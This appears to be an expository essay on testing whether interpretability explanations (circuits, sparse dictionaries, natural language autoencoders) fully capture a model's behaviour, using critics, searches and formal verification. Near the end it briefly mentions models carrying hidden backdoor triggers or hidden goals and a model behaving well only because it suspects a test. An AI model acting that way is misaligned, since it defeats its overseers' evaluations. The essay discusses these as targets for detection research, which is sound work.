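
$$\text{passive: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[d(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{searching: } \max_{x\in X} d(x).$$

Every input the search finds gives a lower bound on the maximum. The film-review word list has an average of 0.10, but its maximum is 1 because a single "not good" review separates the list from the network. The patched list has a lower average, 0.03, but its maximum is still 1. The maximum shows that each list fails completely on some input, but not that the patched list is better.

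The equivalence test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* is a passive critic. It uses random task data to check whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other. The paper tested six circuits from the literature. Those hard-coded into a model had the expected properties, while those discovered in trained models had them to varying degrees. A circuit that fails only on an unusual kind of input could still pass the equivalence test, because a random sample would contain few such inputs.

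### A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 inputs

Suppose a loan-scoring network rejects everyone who lists a particular employer, and about 1 in 10,000 applicants do. A surrogate accepts these applicants but otherwise matches the network exactly. The best passive critic then has an advantage of 0.0001, so its accuracy is at most 50.005%. Detecting this advantage with 95% probability would take about 1.1 billion held-out examples, by the approximation Lopez-Paz and Oquab give for the classifier test.

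Running both systems on the same applications is far more efficient, because both are deterministic and a single disagreement proves that they differ. The chance that n random applications include at least one from this employer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n,$$

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 applications. If 30,000 applications produce no disagreement, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that the systems disagree on fewer than 1 in 10,000. For a bank with a million applicants a year, that still allows for up to 100 wrong predictions of the network's decision.

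One application that names the employer would reveal the omission, but the researcher has to find it. A search works best when small differences lead to large ones, for example if the network also gives slightly lower scores to applicants from similar employers. If only one exact name triggers the rejection and there are no smaller differences to follow, an automated search may do no better than random sampling.

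### Removing the same parts from both systems

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) contains an early search of this kind, over interventions instead of inputs. It explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Then, Anna and Paul went to the shop. Paul gave a drink to" with "Anna", a task called indirect object identification. The proposed circuit contains 26 of the 144 attention heads. The researchers measured performance by F, the average difference between the model's raw scores for the correct name and the repeated one. The full model's F was 3.56, and the circuit's was within 0.46 of that, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

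The researchers had reason to suspect this comparison was too easy to pass. When they switched off all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A circuit with only one of two redundant mechanisms could match the model on every ordinary input, as in the two-node example.

They therefore proposed a completeness criterion. Remove the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compare what remains. The circuit is complete if the incompleteness score

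$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset K of the circuit. In the two-node example, removing node A leaves the A-only circuit with nothing, while the full network still works through B, so the score is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers chose sets in three ways. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads with the same function gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when the researchers optimised K greedily, one head at a time, to maximise the score, they found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original performance. Most of the sets found this way mixed heads with different functions and had no obvious interpretation.

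The greedy search was less useful for comparing circuits. The researchers also tested a naive circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the correct name. It came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, closer than the main circuit did. Random and group-wise removals easily showed that the naive circuit was less complete than the main one, but the greedy search found similarly large scores for both, which showed only that each left something out. F is also an average over sentences, so even the greedy search could miss errors that cancel.

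*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a simpler measure, called "kill", of the effect of removing the whole circuit from the model. The score is 1 if disrupting the circuit has the same effect as disrupting all the components under consideration. A low score means that the rest of the model can compensate. The measure requires no search, but it tests only one of the many possible removals.

An explanation can also suggest which inputs to try. The circuit identifies the correct name partly by detecting that the other name occurs twice, so *Interpretability in the Wild* tested prompts with an added sentence that repeated the correct name as well. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, as a control, the rate was only 0.4%. The explanation had correctly predicted a weakness of the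 model. However, a search guided only by an explanation is unlikely to find what that explanation omits.

### The worst of a million input pairs

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the best-known test of circuits on their worst inputs, examined three published circuits in small models. The first is the indirect-object circuit. The second completes phrases such as "The voyage lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, and the third predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

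For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's next-token probabilities to the circuit's. They repeated the test with replacement inputs that matched the prompt more closely, as in the original studies. For the indirect-object task, they changed only the names and kept the place and object.

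| Circuit | Replacement inputs | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python argument | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python argument | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Later year | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With matched inputs, the indirect-object circuit's largest divergence from the model was 15 times the mean. The prompts with the largest divergences looked ordinary. In the worst unmatched case, Sean gives someone a basketball after going to a house with Tiffany. The model predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit predicted "them". Many of the worst prompts mentioned a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculated that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

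A circuit's output can diverge widely from the model's even when both have the same most likely answer, as they did in all ten of the worst unmatched cases for the later-year circuit. As one could predict from the task, the divergence was largest when the prompt contained a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, and the replacement contained an early one such as 1601, which allows almost any.

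Despite its title, the study took the largest divergences from a random sample rather than searching for inputs that produce them. A behaviour that occurs on 1 prompt in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 random prompts. Random sampling does allow a statistical guarantee about percentiles. With 1,049 independent samples, the sixth-largest divergence is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. The study's million pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same inputs, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them as only 1,000 samples here.

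### Errors that the circuit does not reproduce

Later work supports the main conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites the 2024 results when it warns that aggregate faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a class of such failures by separating the prompts the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong.

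GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. The circuit from the 2022 study, run with average activations in place of everything outside it, matched the model's choice on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. These figures imply that a critic shown the prompts and the chosen names could reach an advantage of only about 0.012 on random prompts, but 0.85 on prompts the model got wrong.

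Errors are rare in this task, but rarity does not fully explain the problem. Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the difficult science questions that Zhang and colleagues used to find a circuit. A circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices on test questions but only 54.4% of its errors. Part of the gap arises because models often err when two answers have nearly equal scores, so a small disturbance can change the choice. Comparing errors with correct answers chosen by equally narrow margins shrank several of the gaps, but others remained. One circuit for the Python task reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

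The researchers then searched for the missing parts of the indirect-object circuit by adding heads at particular positions in the sentence. They chose additions that reproduced more of the model's errors without losing many correct answers. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the original circuit reproduced 14.22% of the errors and the extended one 75.11%. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random extensions with a similar structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, so the improvement did not come just from having more heads.

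The extension gained 137 errors, and Zhang and colleagues traced one way it produced them to the object in the sentence. When they replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", the extended circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The 2022 explanation gave the object no role, but this result shows that the object can affect the answer through heads the 2022 circuit left out. It doesn't confirm the speculation about romantic contexts, because the new study did not identify which property of the object mattered.

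### Proving an upper limit

When a search finds an input where the explanation fails, the worst error is at least as large as the error on that input. If the search finds nothing, such an input may still exist. Formal verification can give an upper limit on the worst error by calculating a range that must contain every output for a region of inputs.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine both approaches for sparse dictionaries. For each sentence, they define a region H of activations around those that the sentence and close variations of it produce at one layer. The dictionary's worst error in the region is

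$$\delta^* = \max_{x \in H} \|x - \hat{x}\|_\infty,$$

where x̂ is the reconstruction and the double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest difference in any single number. A search for bad activations gives a lower bound on δ*, and verification gives an upper bound. The upper bound may be much too high, because the verifier replaces curved or broken functions with simpler ranges that contain them.

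In GPT-2, both bounds were generally higher in later layers. The rise in the lower bound shows that the dictionaries became less accurate there, so the increase was not just due to the verifier producing looser bounds. Ladner and Althoff then retrained a dictionary for layer 6 to keep the error small throughout each region, which cut the verified upper bound by about 90%. The retrained dictionary used 13.9 active features per activation instead of 74.4, but reconstructed the original sentences slightly less accurately.

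Retraining the dictionary improved its stability guarantee over larger regions but weakened it close to the original activations. The median verified bound fell from about 320 to 95 when each number in the activation could change by up to 0.1, but rose from about 11 to 30 when each could change by only 0.01.

A smaller reconstruction error did not make the explanation stable. The researchers could prove that two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 throughout the region, but the verifier could not rule out that the others would drop out. Some of this instability may be appropriate, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the mildest variations, and a good explanation may need to change when the model's behaviour does.

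These guarantees also apply to only one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff hope to link them so that the possible outputs of each block of the model fit inside the region verified for the next, but the current regions are too small, by a factor of about five for the GPT-2 dictionary at layer 6. The guarantees also concern the size of the reconstruction error rather than its effect on the model's answers.

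Verification can compare outputs directly when the networks are small. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a network and its circuit into one network with a shared input, then use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance. On four image datasets, circuits that researchers would accept after testing sample inputs stayed within the tolerance throughout the region around those inputs in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. Circuits chosen with the verifier did so in every case and were slightly larger, averaging 19.2 components instead of 16.5 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. But finding each circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are too limited for state-of-the-art models.

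### Provers, verifiers and another kind of completeness

A search can also choose parts of an explanation. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026), three networks play a game over an image that another system has turned into a list of concepts. Merlin selects a few concepts to help a classifier called Arthur identify the image, and Morgana selects a few to mislead it. Arthur receives only the selected concepts, with no indication of which network chose them, and can give no answer.

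Two scores describe the result:

$$\text{completeness} = \Pr[A(S) = y], \qquad \text{soundness} = \Pr[A(\hat{S}) \in \{y, \bot\}].$$

Here y is the correct label, A(S) is Arthur's answer to Merlin's selection S, Ŝ is Morgana's selection, and ⊥ means that Arthur refuses to answer. In training, Merlin learns to increase Arthur's accuracy, Morgana learns to reduce it, and Arthur learns to do well with both.

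This "completeness" is ordinary accuracy on the true labels. There is no separate target model to explain, because Arthur makes the predictions. The system's completeness on CIFAR-100 was 83.3%, compared with 81.5% accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard image network. This shows that 32 selected concepts contain enough information to classify most of the images, but not that ResNet-50 uses those concepts. To measure completeness in the sense used here, a researcher would have to replace the true label y with the target model's answer, including its mistakes.

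Soundness is closer to a searching critic, since it measures how often an adversary fails to find concepts that produce a wrong answer. A high soundness score means little on its own, because Arthur could score 100% by always refusing to answer. An earlier version of the method, which selects pixels instead of concepts, had a soundness of 96.3% on CIFAR-100 but a completeness of only 15.3%.

The theory behind the game shows how much depends on the strength of the search. For one class against all others, let the precision be the probability that two images that share Merlin's selected concepts agree on whether they belong to the class. Turan and colleagues give the bound

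$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s}{1 - \varepsilon_c + (\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s/B}.$$

The errors ε_c and ε_s are the shortfalls in completeness and soundness for that class, and B measures the imbalance between the class and the rest. The quantity κ measures how far concepts can be concentrated in a few images on one side and spread across many on the other. The quantity α compares Morgana's success at finding convincing concepts with Merlin's.

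Suppose ε_c is 0.05, ε_s is 0.01, and κ and B are both 1. If Morgana searches as well as Merlin, α is 1 and the precision is at least 0.94. This lower bound falls to 0.44 if Morgana is a hundredth as successful and the measured errors stay the same. Turan and colleagues note that κ and α generally cannot be estimated from data, so they use the theory as motivation and do not calculate the bound for their experiments. Their soundness scores therefore measure how well Arthur resists the Morgana they trained, and a better search might mislead Arthur more often.

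### Which inputs a search may use

Almost any simple surrogate fails somewhere, so the result of a search depends heavily on which inputs and interventions the critic is allowed to try. The researcher should set these limits in advance, based on what the explanation claims. If a circuit is meant to explain only how a model completes sentences about two people, its failure on strings of random characters is not evidence against it.

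In the table of divergences, allowing any replacement input raised the indirect-object circuit's mean divergence from 0.59 to 5.15. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend allowing any replacement on the grounds that the place and object have no role in the published explanation, the task does not require them, and the replacement inputs still follow the same sentence pattern. Allowing any replacement fairly tests the claim that the object is irrelevant, for the same reason that causal scrubbing may swap anything that is irrelevant under a hypothesis. It is less suitable for estimating how closely the circuit follows the model in the original experiments, where the objects matched.

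Which inputs are fair also depends on how the explanation will be used. Realistic inputs are enough for explaining everyday behaviour. If a safety team relies on the explanation to predict what a model will do when users try to manipulate it, unusual inputs are also fair as long as users can produce them. Changes to internal activations are harder to justify this way, because users cannot make them directly, but they are still fair tests of claims about mechanisms, such as the claim that a circuit includes every head that can perform a given function.

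The search should compare the surrogate with the target model on the same changed input, whatever kinds of changes it is allowed to make. Ladner and Althoff's error bound makes this comparison. Their count of retained features instead compares the dictionary's features before and after the change, so a drop in the count could come from the dictionary or from the model.

A search can also produce false discoveries when the systems answer at random. Suppose both say "yes" to every input with probability 0.5, and the researcher samples ten answers from each system on 10,000 inputs. On about two of the inputs, one system will say "yes" at least nine times and the other at most once, although the systems are identical. A search that keeps the largest differences will select these inputs. The researcher should therefore collect new answers for every input the search finds, and run the same search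 on two copies of the target model to measure the noise floor, the difference that chance alone produces.

One confirmed failure is weak evidence about the explanation as a whole. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the model on a single input by coincidence, and that adding components can worsen the match on that input even as the circuit's overall function gets closer to the model's. A researcher who revised the circuit only to improve the match on its worst input could therefore reject a change that improves it overall.

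A researcher learns more by treating the failure as a sign that a wider group of inputs may also fail, and then sampling that group at random. In the loan example, the researcher could generate many applications that name the employer and find that the systems disagree on all of them. The researcher could then count how many real applicants name that employer and calculate that the group contributes 0.0001 to the passive critic's advantage.

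## What passing the critic does and does not show

When neither a passive nor a searching critic can tell a surrogate from its target model, it is tempting to conclude that the explanation is complete. The argument for this has two premises:

1. If an explanation omits something that matters, the surrogate behaves differently from the target model.
2. A good critic detects the difference.

If both premises are true, a surrogate that no good critic can detect omits nothing that matters. The argument is valid, but both premises have exceptions, and even if the conclusion is true, it implies less than it seems to.

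### A backup that never switches on

Suppose a chatbot refuses questions about explosives because one mechanism recognises the topic. A backup mechanism would refuse the same questions if the main one failed, but the main one never fails on the test data. A surrogate with only the main mechanism gives the same answers as the chatbot on that data, so even the best possible critic has an advantage of zero. If the developer then disables the main mechanism so that mining engineers can use the chatbot, the surrogate predicts that the chatbot will answer, but the backup takes over and it keeps refusing.

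The omission had no effect on the tested behaviour, but it mattered to the developer. A critic that could switch off parts of both systems might have found it, since researchers found the real backups in GPT-2 small this way. Such tests have their own risk. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about interventions that may activate normally dormant pathways. An explanation based on them could misrepresent how the network usually works. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations were still useful for predicting and controlling the network.

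A researcher can make the premise true by definition if they count an omission as important only when it changes the answer to one of the declared queries. The conclusion then applies only to those queries.

### A pattern too hard to learn

Suppose a company watermarks its language model's writing. At 20 places in each text, the model chooses between two synonyms, such as "big" and "large", according to a secret key and the preceding words. A surrogate picks between them at random with equal odds. A critic with the key could check whether all 20 choices match it. They always do for the real model, but only in about one text in a million for the surrogate, so this critic's advantage is almost exactly 1. If the watermark is cryptographically sound, no practical critic without the key can do better than guessing, however many texts it trains on.

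A critic without the key can't detect a watermark encoded in the choice of synonyms, though few people would mind if an explanation left that out. The omission would matter more if the synonyms encoded a user's private data, which the same critic would also be unable to detect.

Changing "a good critic" to "the best possible critic" would make the premise true, but nobody can run such a critic on long texts. Researchers can establish only that the critics they trained found no difference on the queries they chose.

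### An exact copy passes

An exact copy of the target model leaves nothing out, but it is as unreadable as the original, so completeness alone does not make something an explanation.

Copies are not always obvious. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions has up to 1,048,576 endpoints, enough to reproduce any classifier with 20 yes-or-no inputs by listing every case. A one-line program that calls the original network is also a perfect surrogate. Designers of autoencoders face a similar problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a network could copy its input if its internal code were as large as the input, so designers restrict the code to force a concise description.

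A limit on the surrogate's size can exclude such copies. Since any particular limit is somewhat arbitrary, it makes sense to report the best score at each size k:

$$A(k) = \min_{e:\ \mathrm{size}(e)\le k} \mathrm{TV}(P, Q_e),$$

where Q_e is the distribution of inputs and answers when the surrogate e answers. The curve can only stay level or fall as k grows, because a larger limit still allows every smaller surrogate. For the film reviews, with decision trees as surrogates, it looks like this:

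| Endpoints in the tree | Best tree | Best critic's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always "negative" | 0.48 |
| 2 | "Positive" if the review contains "good" | 0.10 |
| 3 | As above, but "negative" for "not good" | 0.03 |
| 4 | As above, but "positive" for "not bad" | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first question, and a reader can decide whether covering the rarer phrases is worth the extra questions. With only four phrases, the tree with four endpoints is readable and lists every case. For a real network, the curve would probably reach zero only when the explanation was too large for anyone to read.

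A point on the measured curve is too high if the researcher fails to find the best surrogate of that size, and too low if the critic is weak. Size is only a rough guide to readability. It has to include everything the surrogate calls, or the one-line program would score best. Even a short tree doesn't help if it tests unnamed internal numbers.

### Many explanations can pass at once

Even with a limit on size, several incompatible explanations may pass. Méloux and colleagues tested this with networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, had learned to compute the exclusive-or of its inputs. They asked how it did so, because a network can build exclusive-or from simpler logical steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it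 could check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and return true if either check succeeds.

The researchers searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to assign each remaining neuron a logical step, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. This gave 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting from the explanation, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

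Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks.

All 85 circuits give the right label every time, so a critic that sees only inputs and labels has an advantage of zero against each. A critic that saw the network's unrounded output would probably reject many of them. But the 159 placements all passed tests that intervene on the network's internals, and they differ on which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it, so a critic that judged only the results of those interventions could not choose between them either.

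These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. They also consider the reply that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts behaviour and helps people control it. That seems reasonable for someone who wants a usable stand-in for the network, but less reassuring for someone checking whether it computes something in a dangerous way, because one passing explanation may describe a safe mechanism and another an unsafe one.

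### Explanations in plain English

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are a hard case because their explanations are ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation from the target model and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Both begin as copies of the target model and first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier writing style.

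The descriptions are under 500 tokens and the source texts are longer, so the verbalizer cannot succeed by copying everything, although it does quote some sentences. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

The descriptions have been useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. In another test, Opus was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. This steered the model successfully about half the time.

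Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. They imagine a description whose first clause says that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause gives the reconstructor all it needs, deleting the second, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score. If the second clause does affect the reconstruction, it improves the score when it moves the reconstruction closer to the real activation, whether or not the clause is true.

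Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic concede that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The descriptions often contain false details, such as a historical source that the text never mentions. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The verbalizer might also infer things that the activation does not contain, or be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them with other methods.

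Šekrst and Geld reply that the deleted claims all concerned the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what the model was doing. They add that independent checks are hardest to find for the behaviours that matter most, such as hidden goals.

Later experiments on open models partly support the objection. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. It picked the correct description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is not clearly better than guessing. The experiment assumed that the original descriptions were true. If some of the claims were already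 false before the change, those comparisons were between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reran the training recipe on three open models and found that false details became more common as reconstruction improved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that reconstruction can depend on a description's wording even when its content is false.

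A critic would solve a different problem, which *Understanding Confabulation* also shows: squared error gives no credit for a more informative description if the average of the activations that fit it stays the same. Suppose activations point north, south, east or west equally often. A description that narrows this to "north or south" leaves the average at the centre, so the best guess is no closer. If a surrogate instead picks at random from the activations that fit the description, a critic that can work out the real activation from the input would have an advantage of 0.75 without the description and 0.50 with it, so its score would reflect the improvement.

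But a critic could not expose the false clause about social class. It would compare the target model's behaviour on real and rebuilt activations, and a clause that does not affect the rebuilt activation cannot affect that behaviour. Testing the clause requires a prediction about the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the clause and rebuilding the activation. If the activation stays the same, the researcher should mark the clause as unverified. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and check whether the model behaves as the clause implies.

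### Helping someone predict the model

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by whether they help someone predict what a model will do. Its system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B gave the range of values returned by the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 answers. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

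The researchers turned such experiments into questions about whether an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted the answers. In one condition it saw only the transcript and the proposed edit. In the others it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations.

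None of the tools improved its predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings did not change it. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already contained both. The natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly attributed the behaviour to that part of the prompt for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four cases, including the Russian answer, in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

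This result is disappointing for the tools, but it has limits. The predictor could not edit prompts or activations, because that would mean running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The behaviours also had causes that a prompt edit could reveal. In the discussion of the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers wrote that the tools should help most where such edits are difficult. For example, a model may behave well only because it suspects a test, and it is hard to write a realistic scenario in which it could kill someone. In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive for now.

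CHIVE's result does not show how detectable a surrogate built from these tools would be, because prediction and detection test different things. A critic compares two running systems, and nobody has to understand either. A prediction test measures what a reader gains from an explanation beyond what the reader already knew, so a true explanation can score zero if the reader would have guessed it anyway. No critic could distinguish an exact copy of Gemma's weights from the original, but the copy would not help a reader who could not run it. The sentence "Gemma relies on the parameter names" would help a reader predict the effect of renaming them, but it covers too little of what Gemma does to serve as a surrogate for the whole model.

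A researcher can combine the two tests by treating the reader and the explanation together as the surrogate. The reader predicts the model's answers, and a critic tries to tell these predictions from the real answers. A second critic does the same for a reader without the explanation. If the first critic has a lower advantage than the second, the explanation helped. The experiment that replaced parts of Pythia with English descriptions was similar. Llama was the reader, but the experiment used a fixed measure of error instead of a critic.

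### Three choices behind every score

Researchers disagree about faithfulness even for much simpler explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that score the importance of each input feature or pick out a few important ones. They trace disagreements between metrics to three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

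One constructed model has four features and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Each of three explanations assigns an importance to every feature, and its two highest-ranked features form a short list.

| Top two features | Error in predicting the effect of removing each feature (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
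|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric ranks a different explanation highest, and none of these rankings is wrong, because the metrics measure different things. A list can contain enough information to support an answer even if the answer doesn't depend on that list.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the use of an explanation should guide these choices. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its main reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high card balances together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. A common method splits the joint effect equally, 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting an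 error in the card balances alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either item in the notice. The method divides responsibility for the score sensibly, but the applicant wouldn't learn from the notice which correction would help most.

A critic learns which differences count as evidence, so the researcher doesn't have to fix a formula for this in advance. The researcher still has to choose the inputs and interventions, and whether to report an average or the worst case. Two researchers with equally good critics could therefore rank the same surrogates differently.

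### What a critic's success proves

Most of these objections apply to surrogates that pass. They are much weaker when a critic succeeds, because even a weak critic that clearly beats the noise floor on new data has detected a real difference in behaviour.

The best argument for using a critic is that researchers don't have to list in advance what might be missing. Suppose a medical chatbot advises people to see a doctor about a headache after a fall, but its surrogate never does. A researcher who compared average length, tone and accuracy might never notice. A critic trained on the questions and answers could learn this difference, and the answers it classified most confidently would show the researcher where to look.

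Those verdicts show where the systems differ but not why, and the researcher may have to read many answers to find the pattern. A system like CHIVE could do part of that work by editing the critic's top-ranked inputs and checking which edits make the difference disappear. Each CHIVE investigation costs about one or two dollars, so a researcher could afford to run hundreds. Nobody appears to have combined a critic with such a system.

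Each repair also makes the surrogate larger. A rule about headaches after falls might be worth adding, but adding a rule for every difference the critic finds would gradually turn the surrogate into the unreadable copy. The curve of the critic's advantage against the surrogate's size helps in deciding whether to add a rule, because it shows how much each additional rule reduces that advantage.
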